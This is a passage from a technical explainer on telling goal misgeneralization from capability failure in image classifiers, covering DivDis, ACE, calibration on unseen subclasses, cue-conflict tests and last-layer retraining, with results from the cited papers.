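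Here $p(a,b)$ is how often one head answers $a$ while the other answers $b$. The sum is zero when one head's answer does not help predict the other's. Lee and colleagues preferred this sum to directly rewarding disagreement, because a head could always give the opposite answer while relying on the same features.

In the four-rule example, if all four kinds of object are equally common in the unlabelled data, shape and colour are the only two rules whose answers are independent. "Both" and "either" disagree on every red line and yellow gem, but they aren't independent, because every object that satisfies "both" also satisfies "either". So DivDis with two heads would tend to find shape and colour, and a single label would then be enough to choose between them. But the method's objective produces this narrowing, which would happen even if the designers had meant "both".

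After training, DivDis ranks the new photographs by how much the heads disagree, requests labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of water birds and land birds against water or land, after removing every training photograph in which bird and background didn't match. They scored each method on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis got 82.4% of those photographs right. A pair of independently trained networks got 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better one raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to classify by background.

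DivDis works best when the two concepts really are independent in the new data, which for evenly balanced concepts means that they disagree on half the cases. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, wanted a method that didn't depend on this. Their method, ACE, needs only a minimum value for the *mix rate*, the share of new cases on which the concepts disagree. With two heads, training works as follows:

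1. Both heads learn to fit the labeled training photographs.
2. For each unlabelled photograph $x$, let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the two heads give to "dog". ACE computes the probability of each kind of disagreement, $p_1(1-p_2)$ for "dog, cat" and $(1-p_1)p_2$ for "cat, dog".
3. It selects the $k$ photographs with the highest probability of "dog, cat" (set $A$) and the $k$ with the highest probability of "cat, dog" (set $B$). The assumed minimum mix rate determines $k$.
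4. It treats those disagreements as if they were correct labels and trains both heads to be more confident in them.
5. It repeats the selection with every new batch of photographs, and raises the assumed mix rate from zero to its full value over the course of training.

If we leave out the weights that balance the terms, the quantity that training lowers is

$$L = L_{\text{train}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in A}\big[-\log p_1(x) - \log(1-p_2(x))\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in B}\big[-\log(1-p_1(x)) - \log p_2(x)\big]$$

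where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the two heads' loss on the labeled photographs. For example, suppose the heads give a Dalmatian probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 of being a dog. The probability of "dog, cat" is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If this is among the highest in the batch, training pushes 0.8 up toward 1 and 0.3 down toward 0. With 64 unlabelled photographs in a batch and an assumed mix rate of 0.1, ACE selects three photographs for each kind of disagreement. The other 58 have no effect on this part of the loss, so the heads remain free to agree on them.

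Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on the original Waterbirds, where a few training photographs break the correlation between bird and background, so the mismatched combinations are rare in this test rather than unseen. The two versions of ACE assume minimum mix rates of 0.1 and 0.5.

| Method | Bird correct | Background correct | Bird correct, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
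| ACE, 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The middle column matters most for diagnosis. None of these methods received background labels, but one head of ACE learned to classify backgrounds with 90.7% accuracy, so ACE had recovered both the intended concept and the rival one. DivDis did nearly as well on birds but much worse on backgrounds.

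They also ran the methods on six data sets with complete correlation, varying the true mix rate and averaging the results. ACE with an assumed rate of 0.5 did best when the true rate was 0.5 or more, but did poorly when it was lower. They used the test labels to decide which head stood for which concept, so these scores don't reflect the difficulty of choosing a head without those labels.

Aligned AI, the company where two of the ACE researchers work, turned the same problem into a benchmark called HappyFaces. In the labeled photographs, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it, and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabeled photographs include some mismatches. A program has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, and its score is their average accuracy when all four combinations of expression and word are equally common. Two classifiers that both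 classify by the word would score 75%, because they would get all the words and half the expressions right, so only a higher score is evidence that a program has separated the two concepts.

The benchmark doesn't designate either concept as the correct one. Calling the smiling face marked "SAD" sad is a mistake if the goal is to detect emotions, and correct if the goal is to read text. But the designers decided in advance that only two concepts count. "Smiling and marked HAPPY" also fits the labeled photographs, and a program that learned it would be penalized.

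Knowledge of the situation sometimes justifies the narrowing. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a simulated vault where sensors report whether a diamond is still inside. The reports are always accurate in the trusted training data, so "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report it" always agree. In the new data, tampering can make the sensors report a diamond that is gone, but nobody tampers when the diamond is safe. Only one kind of mismatch can occur, so two rules fit instead of four, and the head that outputs "no" on the mismatches must be the one that tracks the diamond. ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on the standard measure of how well a detector separates real diamonds from faked reports. The best method checked for signs of tampering and used sensor readings from the untrusted data, which ACE did not use.

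The new vault cases were also generally harder than the training cases. Daniels and colleagues warned that this could make the heads disagree even where the two concepts agree. Such disagreement would come from weak competence rather than from the open concept that the method is meant to detect.

### When a second rule excludes inability

Suppose someone freezes the failed dog-and-cat network's representation and uses a method like ACE to fit new heads to the original labels. If one head fits all the poodles, terriers and cats and also labels Dalmatians correctly, the representation already contained the information needed to tell Dalmatians from cats. The original network most likely failed because it learned a different rule that fit the training labels equally well.

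This argument requires the representation to stay fixed. DivDis and ACE normally train the whole network, and they do so using unlabelled photographs of the new kind. A head that labels Dalmatians correctly after such training shows that this sort of network can learn to recognize them. It doesn't show that the network that failed could already do so. (A related method, last-layer retraining, keeps the representation fixed but gives the new last layer labeled examples.)

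A correct answer on Dalmatians is also weaker evidence than it seems. When two heads disagree about an animal and the only classes are "dog" and "cat", one of them has to answer "dog". If the heads have learned to disagree based on spots, one will label every Dalmatian "dog" without using the muzzle at all. Daniels and colleagues acknowledged that heads may disagree based on unrelated features as long as they still fit the training labels. So the successful head should also have to classify animals that weren't used to fit it, including smooth-haired dogs without spots and, above all, spotted cats.

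A head that passes this test shows that the ability is present, which is the first of the three kinds of evidence for goal misgeneralization. The other head may help with the third kind, because it may have learned the rival concept. If it seems to follow the coat rule, researchers can write that rule down and check whether it predicts the original network's answers on new photographs. Without this check, the other head shows only that another rule was available, and the original network may have used neither head's rule.

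Failing to find a good second rule doesn't prove that a network can't learn one, because the search is unreliable. Benoit and colleagues showed this by training two kinds of network on the same labels with D-BAT, a method similar to DivDis that pushes the rules to disagree completely. With one set of unlabelled photographs, a simple network reached 89.2% accuracy and a more modern one 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. With another set, the simple network reached 55.4% and the modern one 77.0%. Each network could learn a fairly good rule, but the search found it only with suitable unlabelled data.

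Adding more heads did not help in their experiments. On the Waterbirds version without mismatches, D-BAT's best head got 57.1% of the worst combination right with either two or five heads. They also proved that rules can differ widely and still all be useless. For $n$ new cases, there can be $2n - 1$ rules such that any two agree on at most half the cases and none gets more than half right. The red line and the yellow gem are the smallest example. If the designers meant "either", then the rules "shape", "colour" and "both" each differ from the others on at least one of the two objects, and none labels both objects correctly.

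## What can the pattern of errors and the model's confidence show?

A network's wrong answers and its confidence in them don't reliably show whether it can't make out Dalmatians or is applying a different concept. Diagnosing it from these errors alone would be much easier than searching for a second rule, which takes extra training and can fail even when a good rule exists. One would expect scattered, low-confidence answers if the network lacks the ability, and the same high-confidence wrong answer every time if it is applying a different concept. But inability can also produce uniform, confident errors, and a wrong concept can produce low-confidence ones.

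An image network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same photograph, so scatter has to show up across different photographs. (With a language model, researchers can also ask one question many times.) *Confidence* has a specific meaning. The network converts its scores into probabilities, and its confidence is the largest of them. For dogs and cats,

$$p_{\text{dog}}(x) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{dog}}(x)/T}}{e^{s_{\text{dog}}(x)/T} + e^{s_{\text{cat}}(x)/T}}$$

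The *temperature* $T$ is normally 1, which gives a class that leads by 2 points a probability of 88%. At $T = 2$, the same lead gives 73%. Changing the temperature changes the confidence of almost every answer but never which class ranks first. Two networks can therefore use exactly the same rule to choose a class and still have very different confidence.

### Hesitant errors

A network that has learned the wrong concept will have low confidence on that concept's borderline cases. Under the coat rule, for example, it might give a dog with a wavy coat a 55% probability of being a cat, even if it has measured the coat perfectly.

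A network that cannot do a task does not necessarily give scattered answers, either. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' predictions tended to move toward one constant answer as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

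They observed this on eight data sets. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy photographs, sketches of objects that had appeared as photographs in training, skin lesions of patients from other countries, product reviews by new users, and the held-back subclasses of two BREEDS tasks. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the main network's predictions generally were to the constant.

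Kang and colleagues attributed the drift to changes in the model's internal representation. On unfamiliar inputs, the numbers reaching the later layers matched the patterns in the weights less well, so the part of each score that depends on the input, $w \cdot \phi(x)$, shrank. As it approaches zero, only the constant terms $b$ remain. If 60% of the training photographs show dogs and the rest show cats, a difference of $b_{\text{dog}} - b_{\text{cat}} = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ reproduces the training shares, and the model labels every sufficiently strange animal "dog" with 60% confidence. If cats had made up the 60%, the same breakdown would make the model label 100 strange-looking Dalmatians as cats. Those errors would be uniform and made with low confidence, but they would not come from a rival concept.

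*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a similar result for networks that make predictions from tables of data. Under a simplifying assumption, these networks give all very distant inputs the same prediction, so their accuracy on those inputs depends only on how common the predicted label is among them. Other networks produce ever larger outputs as inputs become more distant, according to *Exactness at Inference* (2026). The paper argues that a constant output is in some respects more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling value.

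The drift toward a constant also has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces, a network trained to estimate age moved away from its constant and predicted higher ages. They suspected that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the network was applying a wrong concept, since noise has nothing to do with age. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the predictions, so it would need a test on new images.

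### Confident errors on unseen subclasses

A photograph of an unseen breed is usually much less strange than a noisy image or a sketch, because the lighting, background and camera are ordinary and much of the animal looks familiar. Su and colleagues measured how confident models are on images like these.

They trained five network designs from scratch to predict only broad classes. The designs range from AlexNet (2012) to the more recent ConvNeXt. The ImageNet test has 25 classes, with 383 seen kinds and 3,872 unseen ones. They also used three other families of benchmarks. The two BREEDS tasks cover 17 classes of living things and 26 classes of man-made objects, and each class has two seen and two unseen kinds. The iNaturalist test uses 25 biological orders as its classes and holds back half of their 6,854 species. CIFAR-100 has tiny images in 20 classes, and they trained only the two smaller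 networks on it.

Here are the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, with the smaller ResNet-18 standing in for it on CIFAR-100:

| Test | Accuracy, seen kinds | Accuracy, unseen kinds | Confidence, seen kinds | Confidence, unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| BREEDS, living things | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| BREEDS, objects | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
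| iNaturalist | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% | 44.8% | 90.9% | 78.5% |

Across all the network designs, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on ImageNet, BREEDS and CIFAR-100, and by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points.

A network is well *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers that it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Su and colleagues sorted the answers into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

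$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and ECE stands for expected calibration error. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ECE rose from 2.5 points on seen kinds to 21.7 on unseen ones. The unseen big cats were the worst case. The network got nearly all of them wrong, and its ECE of 80.6 points implies an average confidence of about 86%.

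This doesn't contradict the drift toward a constant. Both groups trained ResNet-18 on the BREEDS living things, where the constant answer would have a confidence of 1/17, or about 6%. In Su and colleagues' results, the model's average confidence fell from 94% to 86%, about a tenth of the way to that level. The confidence moved in the direction Kang and colleagues described, but it was still far from the constant when more than a third of the answers were wrong.

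Confidence also remained somewhat lower for wrong answers than for right ones on unseen kinds, so low confidence was still a warning of error, though a less reliable one than on seen kinds. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 93% of the time on seen ImageNet kinds and 78% of the time on unseen ones.

### Comparing new kinds with damaged images

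To test whether confidence always falls less than accuracy, Su and colleagues applied 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, to photographs of the seen kinds at five levels of severity. For each type, they estimated the severity that would lower ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the unseen kinds did, leaving out types that could not be matched. At the matched severities, averaged over ImageNet, the two BREEDS tasks and iNaturalist, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points and unseen kinds lowered it by 9.9. Corruption lowered confidence more on each of the four.

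Damaging an image causes a fairly pure capability failure, because the network could label most of these photographs before the damage and the right labels haven't changed. Confidence falls less on unseen kinds than on blurred images, which counts against the idea that unseen kinds act on a network like bad photographs. It doesn't establish that the network learned a different concept, because other failures of measurement might reduce confidence less than blur does. Blur weakens many features at once, but a Dalmatian's spots might distort only the network's measurement of the muzzle and push it strongly toward "cat".

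The confidence can also be changed without changing any answers. Su and colleagues chose a temperature that gave good calibration on seen kinds and applied it to the unseen ones. On ImageNet this reduced the calibration error on unseen kinds only from 21.7 to 17.8 points. When they used the labels of the unseen kinds to choose a higher temperature, the error fell to between 2 and 5 points across the tests. No one could do this in practice without knowing which photographs show unseen kinds. It still matters for diagnosis, because dividing all the scores by a number between 2 and 3 would remove most of the excess confidence without changing the network's rule, whatever it is.

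### Networks that barely register novelty

Su and colleagues then checked whether anything in the networks distinguished unseen kinds from seen ones. A standard measure is the probability that a random photograph of an unseen kind gets a higher novelty score than a random photograph of a seen kind, so 0.5 is chance. A score based on low confidence reached about 0.72 on ImageNet and 0.56 on iNaturalist. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs of seen kinds, this score detected only 12 to 16% of those of unseen kinds on ImageNet and BREEDS.

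Another score measures how far a photograph's representation lies from the nearest group of training examples. It did slightly worse than chance, at 0.45 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this to training only on broad labels, which leads the network to place all the kinds in a class close together, so an unseen kind ends up among them.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave a simple demonstration of why this can happen. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and its representations of the two overlapped so much that a distance score detected the dogs with a probability of only 0.537. Dogs were an entirely new class for this network, so detection might be even worse for a new breed of a familiar animal.

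A network might also represent a new feature without using it. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) proposed in *COSTARR* that training gives small weights to features that don't help to separate the known classes, which discards information that could have revealed an unknown class. If the poodles, terriers and cats all had plain coats, a number that tracks spots could end up with a weight close to zero and so have almost no effect on the label or the confidence.

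Pretraining changed these results. Su and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 finer labels, kept its representation fixed, and fitted a new last layer for the 25 broad classes. On unseen kinds, its accuracy fell almost as much as before (28.0 points instead of 30.3), but its confidence fell more (14.5 points instead of 11.2). The distance score reached 0.75. The difference between unseen kinds and damaged images also nearly disappeared. For each point of accuracy lost, confidence fell by 0.52 points on unseen kinds and 0.56 on damaged images.

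The pretrained network was better at detecting novelty and less confident, but it made nearly as many errors. This suggests that confidence depends heavily on whether the representation distinguishes the new kinds, regardless of why the labels are wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained network may have made its errors for different reasons.

The model was also most overconfident on unseen kinds in classes where it had seen few kinds in training (a rank correlation of −0.82), while its calibration error for unseen kinds of dog was only 2.2 points. In the experiment that varied only the number of kinds per class, the gap in calibration error between seen and unseen kinds shrank from 30.6 points with one kind to 22.6 with four. Like the gain in accuracy, this is consistent with both goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization.

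For the models trained from scratch, high confidence is not evidence of a coherent rival concept. They were confident about almost everything that looked like an ordinary photograph, and whether the subclass was new made little difference. Their confidence would be similar whether "cat" scored highest because of the coat rule or because spots had distorted the measurement of the muzzle. These results come from image classifiers, mostly from a single training run of each, and Su and colleagues did not test whether language models behave the same way.

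### Which wrong label the network gives

Which wrong label a network chooses may be better evidence than its confidence, but only when there are more than two classes. A network that only tells dogs from cats has just one wrong label to give a Dalmatian. Su and colleagues used up to 26 classes, but they reported how often the networks were wrong and not which wrong classes they chose, so we can't tell whether the networks labeled most of the unseen big cats "cat".

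Suppose a network knows eleven classes of animal and mislabels 40 Dalmatians. It labels 32 of them "cat" and the other eight various other things. Before the test, a researcher had written down that under the coat rule 80% of the errors would be "cat", with the rest going to other smooth-haired classes. If the network were choosing at random among the ten wrong labels, only 10% of the errors would be "cat". The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the results are under the two explanations:

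$$\frac{0.8^{32} \times 0.2^{8}}{0.1^{32} \times 0.9^{8}} \approx 5 \times 10^{23}$$

This looks like overwhelming evidence for the coat rule. But random choice is a very weak competitor. Cats are furry, have four legs and often sit on sofas, so a network that simply picks the most similar class it knows might also say "cat" most of the time when it misses a dog. If it does so in 70% of its errors, the ratio becomes

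$$\frac{0.8^{32} \times 0.2^{8}}{0.7^{32} \times 0.3^{8}} \approx 2.8$$

A researcher who began with even odds would now give the coat rule a probability of about 74%. The errors are the same, but the coat rule is being compared with a different explanation. The agents-and-devices definition has the same weakness, since its result also depends on which explanations are considered. Both calculations also treat the 40 errors as independent, and 40 photographs of one Dalmatian in one garden would be much weaker evidence.

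Networks make structured errors even when the object is missing and so can't be recognized. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled in the gaps, and asked networks to classify what was left. With 1,000 possible labels, six representative networks were right 13.3% of the time on average. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object's class, almost nine times as many as expected by chance.

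Similarity is itself hard to measure. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) reports a link between how alike two classes look and how often networks confuse them, but only a weak correlation (0.23) between looking alike and being close in meaning. A researcher therefore can't rely on a dictionary or a family tree to find the most similar class. They also can't rely on which known class the tested network responds to most strongly, because *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) found this to be an unreliable measure of similarity for unknown objects in street scenes.

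More Dalmatians would help surprisingly little. If the coat rule is true and predicts "cat" for 80% of the errors, while similarity predicts it for 70%, it takes about 180 errors on average to reach a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 in favor of the coat rule. This assumes that the 70% is exact. If similarity might predict anything from 65% to 80%, no number of Dalmatians will distinguish the two explanations. About four photographs are enough, however, if the coat rule predicts a label for them 80% of the time and similarity predicts that label only 10% of the time.

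Another option is to compare the network with one that is known to follow the rival concept because a researcher trained it on labels for coats. *Error consistency*, the subject of *Beyond accuracy* (2020), measures whether two decision makers are right and wrong on the same images more often than chance would produce. If $c$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_0$ is the share expected by chance, then

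$$\kappa = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

Two networks that are each right on 60% of the images would by chance be both right or both wrong on 52% of them. If they match in this way on 90%, $\kappa$ is about 0.79. As *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out, this measure ignores which wrong label each network gives, so the labels need a separate comparison. The two networks might also fail together because some photographs are difficult for any network. This check, too, works best on photographs where the competing explanations predict different results.

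### Images that separate the explanations

The test needs images on which similarity and the rival concept disagree. For the Dalmatian, the explanations predict the following answers:

| Photograph | Coat rule | Most similar known class | Spots distort the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth-haired Labrador, no spots | cat | dog | dog |
| Curly-haired cat, no spots | dog | cat | cat |
| Dalmatian edited to have a curly coat | dog | dog | cat |

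Only the edited Dalmatian's coat has changed, but the curls also make it more similar to the poodles in the training set. The model's result on it therefore can't show whether the model is using the coat rule or similarity to the training set. Results on the Labrador and the curly-haired cat can distinguish these explanations.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used edited images of this kind in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used only source images that all four of their networks had classified correctly. When an answer matched either cue, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time for people but only 22.1% of the time for ResNet-50. This rose to 81% for a ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in the styles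 of random artworks, so that texture no longer indicated the class.

This seems to show that the ordinary network had learned a different concept from the human one. However, the source images contained both shape and texture, so the network could classify them correctly without being able to recognize shape alone. The same networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, though Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that such images look very unlike ordinary photographs, which could explain part of the gap. Choosing the elephant may therefore reflect a preference for texture, an inability to use shape without it, or both. The retrained network shows that the design can learn to use shape, but it doesn't show that the original network already could.

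Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with these images. Some "textures" still contain recognizable shapes, and often one cue nearly hides the other. The usual score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, so a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let standard networks choose from all their labels, the answers matched the shape on only 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. And if a network's top answer is "rabbit", restricting its choices to "cat" and "dog" will produce an apparent preference for one of them.

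Their replacement uses separate images for shape and texture, from classes that are easy to recognize by one or the other. People inspected every image, and the networks could choose from all their labels. Standard networks then recognized 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, so a failure on one cue was less likely to come from a bad image.

Researchers can also remove a cue instead of setting it against another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued that when cues conflict, a network may choose one because it is more conspicuous, even if it doesn't depend on that cue in ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of small parts. They concluded that such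 networks depend mainly on local shape. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled images, so plenty of usable information remained. But a shuffled photograph is also a very strange input, and some of the network's drop in accuracy may come from a general breakdown rather than the loss of shape.

For the coat rule, a researcher could combine these methods as follows:

1. Write down which label each explanation predicts for each type of photograph, and how often.
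2. Measure similarity without using the network under test. Bersch and colleagues took ten ImageNet classifiers and compared the last-layer weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ for each pair of classes, using the distance $1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert \lVert w_j \rVert}$. They put the distances on a common scale and averaged them. Several of the ten were also among the networks they tested, so they ran extra checks for circularity. A researcher testing the coat rule could simply leave the tested network out of the average. ImageNet classifiers have separate labels for Dalmatians, Labradors and several kinds of cat, so this would work for most of the animals here. People could rate the curly-haired cat, which has no label of its own.
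3. Check each cue separately. People and the network should both be able to tell a rough coat from a smooth one in a close-up, and a dog from a cat when the coat is blurred.
4. Show the network the conflicting photographs, let it choose from all its labels, and count every answer, including those that no explanation predicted.

The third step affects how to interpret the fourth. If the network can't tell dogs from cats once the coat is blurred, it may classify by coat because it can't use any other feature, although the blur itself could also have caused the failure. Unedited photographs of Labradors and curly-haired cats avoid that problem, but those animals differ from the training animals in more than their coats.

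Edited images need their own controls. When Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds, accuracy fell by a further 9 to 19 points from the most to the least similar backgrounds in all 35 networks they tested. A researcher who pastes a Labrador onto a sofa should therefore also paste a poodle onto the same sofa, at the same size and position. If the network also calls the poodle a cat, the sofa or the editing may be the cause.

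## Does the network already hold the information it fails to use?

If the dog-and-cat network already represents muzzles, new weights in its last layer should be enough to make it recognize Dalmatians as dogs. Last-layer retraining tests this directly because it changes those weights without changing the representation.

### Fitting a new last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used the following procedure:

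1. Train a network in the ordinary way, freeze it, and discard its last layer.
2. Collect a small set of labeled examples in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. For dogs and cats, this would mean equal numbers of rough-coated dogs, smooth-coated dogs, rough-coated cats and smooth-coated cats.
3. Run each photograph $x_i$ through the frozen layers and record its representation $\phi(x_i)$.
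4. Fit new weights $w$ and a new constant $b$ to these numbers.
5. Test the result on new photographs.

With $y_i = 1$ for a dog and $-1$ for a cat, the fourth step finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot \phi(x_i) + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term penalizes wrong and hesitant answers. The second pushes weights toward zero, so the new layer drops numbers that it doesn't need.

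A *linear probe* uses the same calculation, but only to test whether a weighted sum of the network's numbers can predict a label. The label can name anything, such as the background of a photograph.

A refit of this kind is one form of the quick tuning in Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, so success suggests that the network already had the ability.

### Birds on the wrong background

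The Waterbirds dataset combines birds cut from one collection of photographs with land or water scenes from another. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images (about 95%).

Kirichenko and colleagues measured *worst-group accuracy*, a network's accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature it classifies worst. They measured it for hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), where only 1% of the images show blond men, and for two text datasets.

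| Data | Label | Spurious feature | Worst group, before refit | Worst group, after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mentions of gender, race, religion and so on | 55.6% | 70.1% |

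The refit made the network less accurate on the common combinations. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful clue for most of the photographs.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatches between bird and background, which is closer to the case of an unseen subclass. The refit raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%.

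The researchers also ran an experiment without any refitting. A network trained without mismatches got 38.4% of the worst group right on ordinary test images, but about 94% when the same birds appeared on plain grey. Its original last layer must therefore have been using features of the birds. The researchers found that the score for a whole image was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. To use invented numbers, if a duck adds 2 points toward "water bird" and a forest adds 3 points toward "land bird", the network classifies a duck in a forest as a land bird by 1 point.

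### Dominoes

In the *Dominoes* images, the spurious feature is much simpler than the core one. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which alone determines the label, shows one of two classes that are harder to tell apart (7 or 9, coat or dress, or car or truck, depending on the version). When the two halves agreed in every training image, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and scored 0% on the worst mismatched combination.

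To test what information these networks hold about the bottom half, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer using balanced labels. The network for 7s and 9s then reached 99% on the worst combination, up from 0%. Blanking out the top half would be a poor test because, as they pointed out, a network might classify an empty top half as a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0.

They compared this with a network trained only on the top halves. With a new last layer, that network reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks, although it had never trained on any of them. The networks trained on whole images with complete correlation did clearly better than this only on 7s and 9s. They did about as well on clothes and vehicles, so those results are not evidence that they had learned anything specific about coats or trucks.

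When 1% or 5% of the training images were mismatched, the refitted networks beat the comparison network on all three kinds of image. Dominoes is therefore better evidence that networks learn the core feature when mismatched images are rare than that they learn it when there are none.

### Why robust training helps

Several training methods aim to make networks rely less on spurious features from the start. One of the most successful, *group DRO*, concentrates training on whichever combination of label and spurious feature currently has the highest loss. It could work by teaching the network better features or by giving existing features better weights.

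In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) refit the last layer of trained networks to test whether robust training methods improve the features or only the weights the last layer gives them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After the refit, it was 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Across six data sets, no robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after the refit, so nearly all of the benefit came from better last-layer weights.

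In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) looked for the mechanism in small networks trained on artificial strings of +1s and −1s. Some neurons specialized in the core feature and others in the spurious one. The spurious neurons remained even after the network had fully learned the core feature, and a refit worked mainly by reducing their weights.

### Retrained networks still respond to spurious features

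Networks trained on photographs don't always separate the two kinds of feature as clearly. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examined photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases showed a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones did. To test the missing combination, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert pasted patches onto some malignant images.

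| Group | Before refit | After refit |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The refit found many more of the cancers without patches, but it also wrongly flagged far more benign lesions without patches. Le and colleagues then mapped the image regions that contributed most to each score, and some maps still highlighted the patch after the refit. They also found individual numbers in the representation that responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. The new last layer kept some of these numbers. Le and colleagues cautioned that such maps may be inaccurate and that one medical data set doesn't settle the general question.

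The labels meant to remove the old shortcut may have created a new one. After the refit, the network classified both benign and malignant lesions more accurately with a patch than without one. In the refit data, real patches appeared only on benign lesions and pasted patches only on malignant ones, so the new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured reliance on each feature by changing the image. On a version of Dominoes with digits above photographs, they replaced one half of an image with the same half of another and recorded how much the output $f(x)$ changed. Write $E_{\text{core}}$ for the change when they replaced the photograph and $E_{\text{spu}}$ for the change when they replaced the digit. The share that depends on the core feature, averaged over images, is

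$$\text{core share} = \frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}}}$$

The ordinary network scored 69.9%, and a refit raised this to 81.6%. A network trained without the spurious correlation reached 95.6%, so the refit removed only part of the dependence on digits.

A probe shows that a weighted sum of the network's activations predicts the label, but the network's last layer may give those activations almost no weight. To find out whether the dog-and-cat network uses muzzles, a researcher has to change the muzzle and see whether the output changes.

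### How much do the new labels teach?

A refit uses labels that the original network never had, so it may teach the task as well as reveal an existing ability. Chew and Wang recently clarified what these labels contribute by comparing refitted networks with ordinary ones that had also trained on the extra balanced data. The refitted networks did better on the mismatched groups of all six data sets tested, so that part of the original result has held up well.

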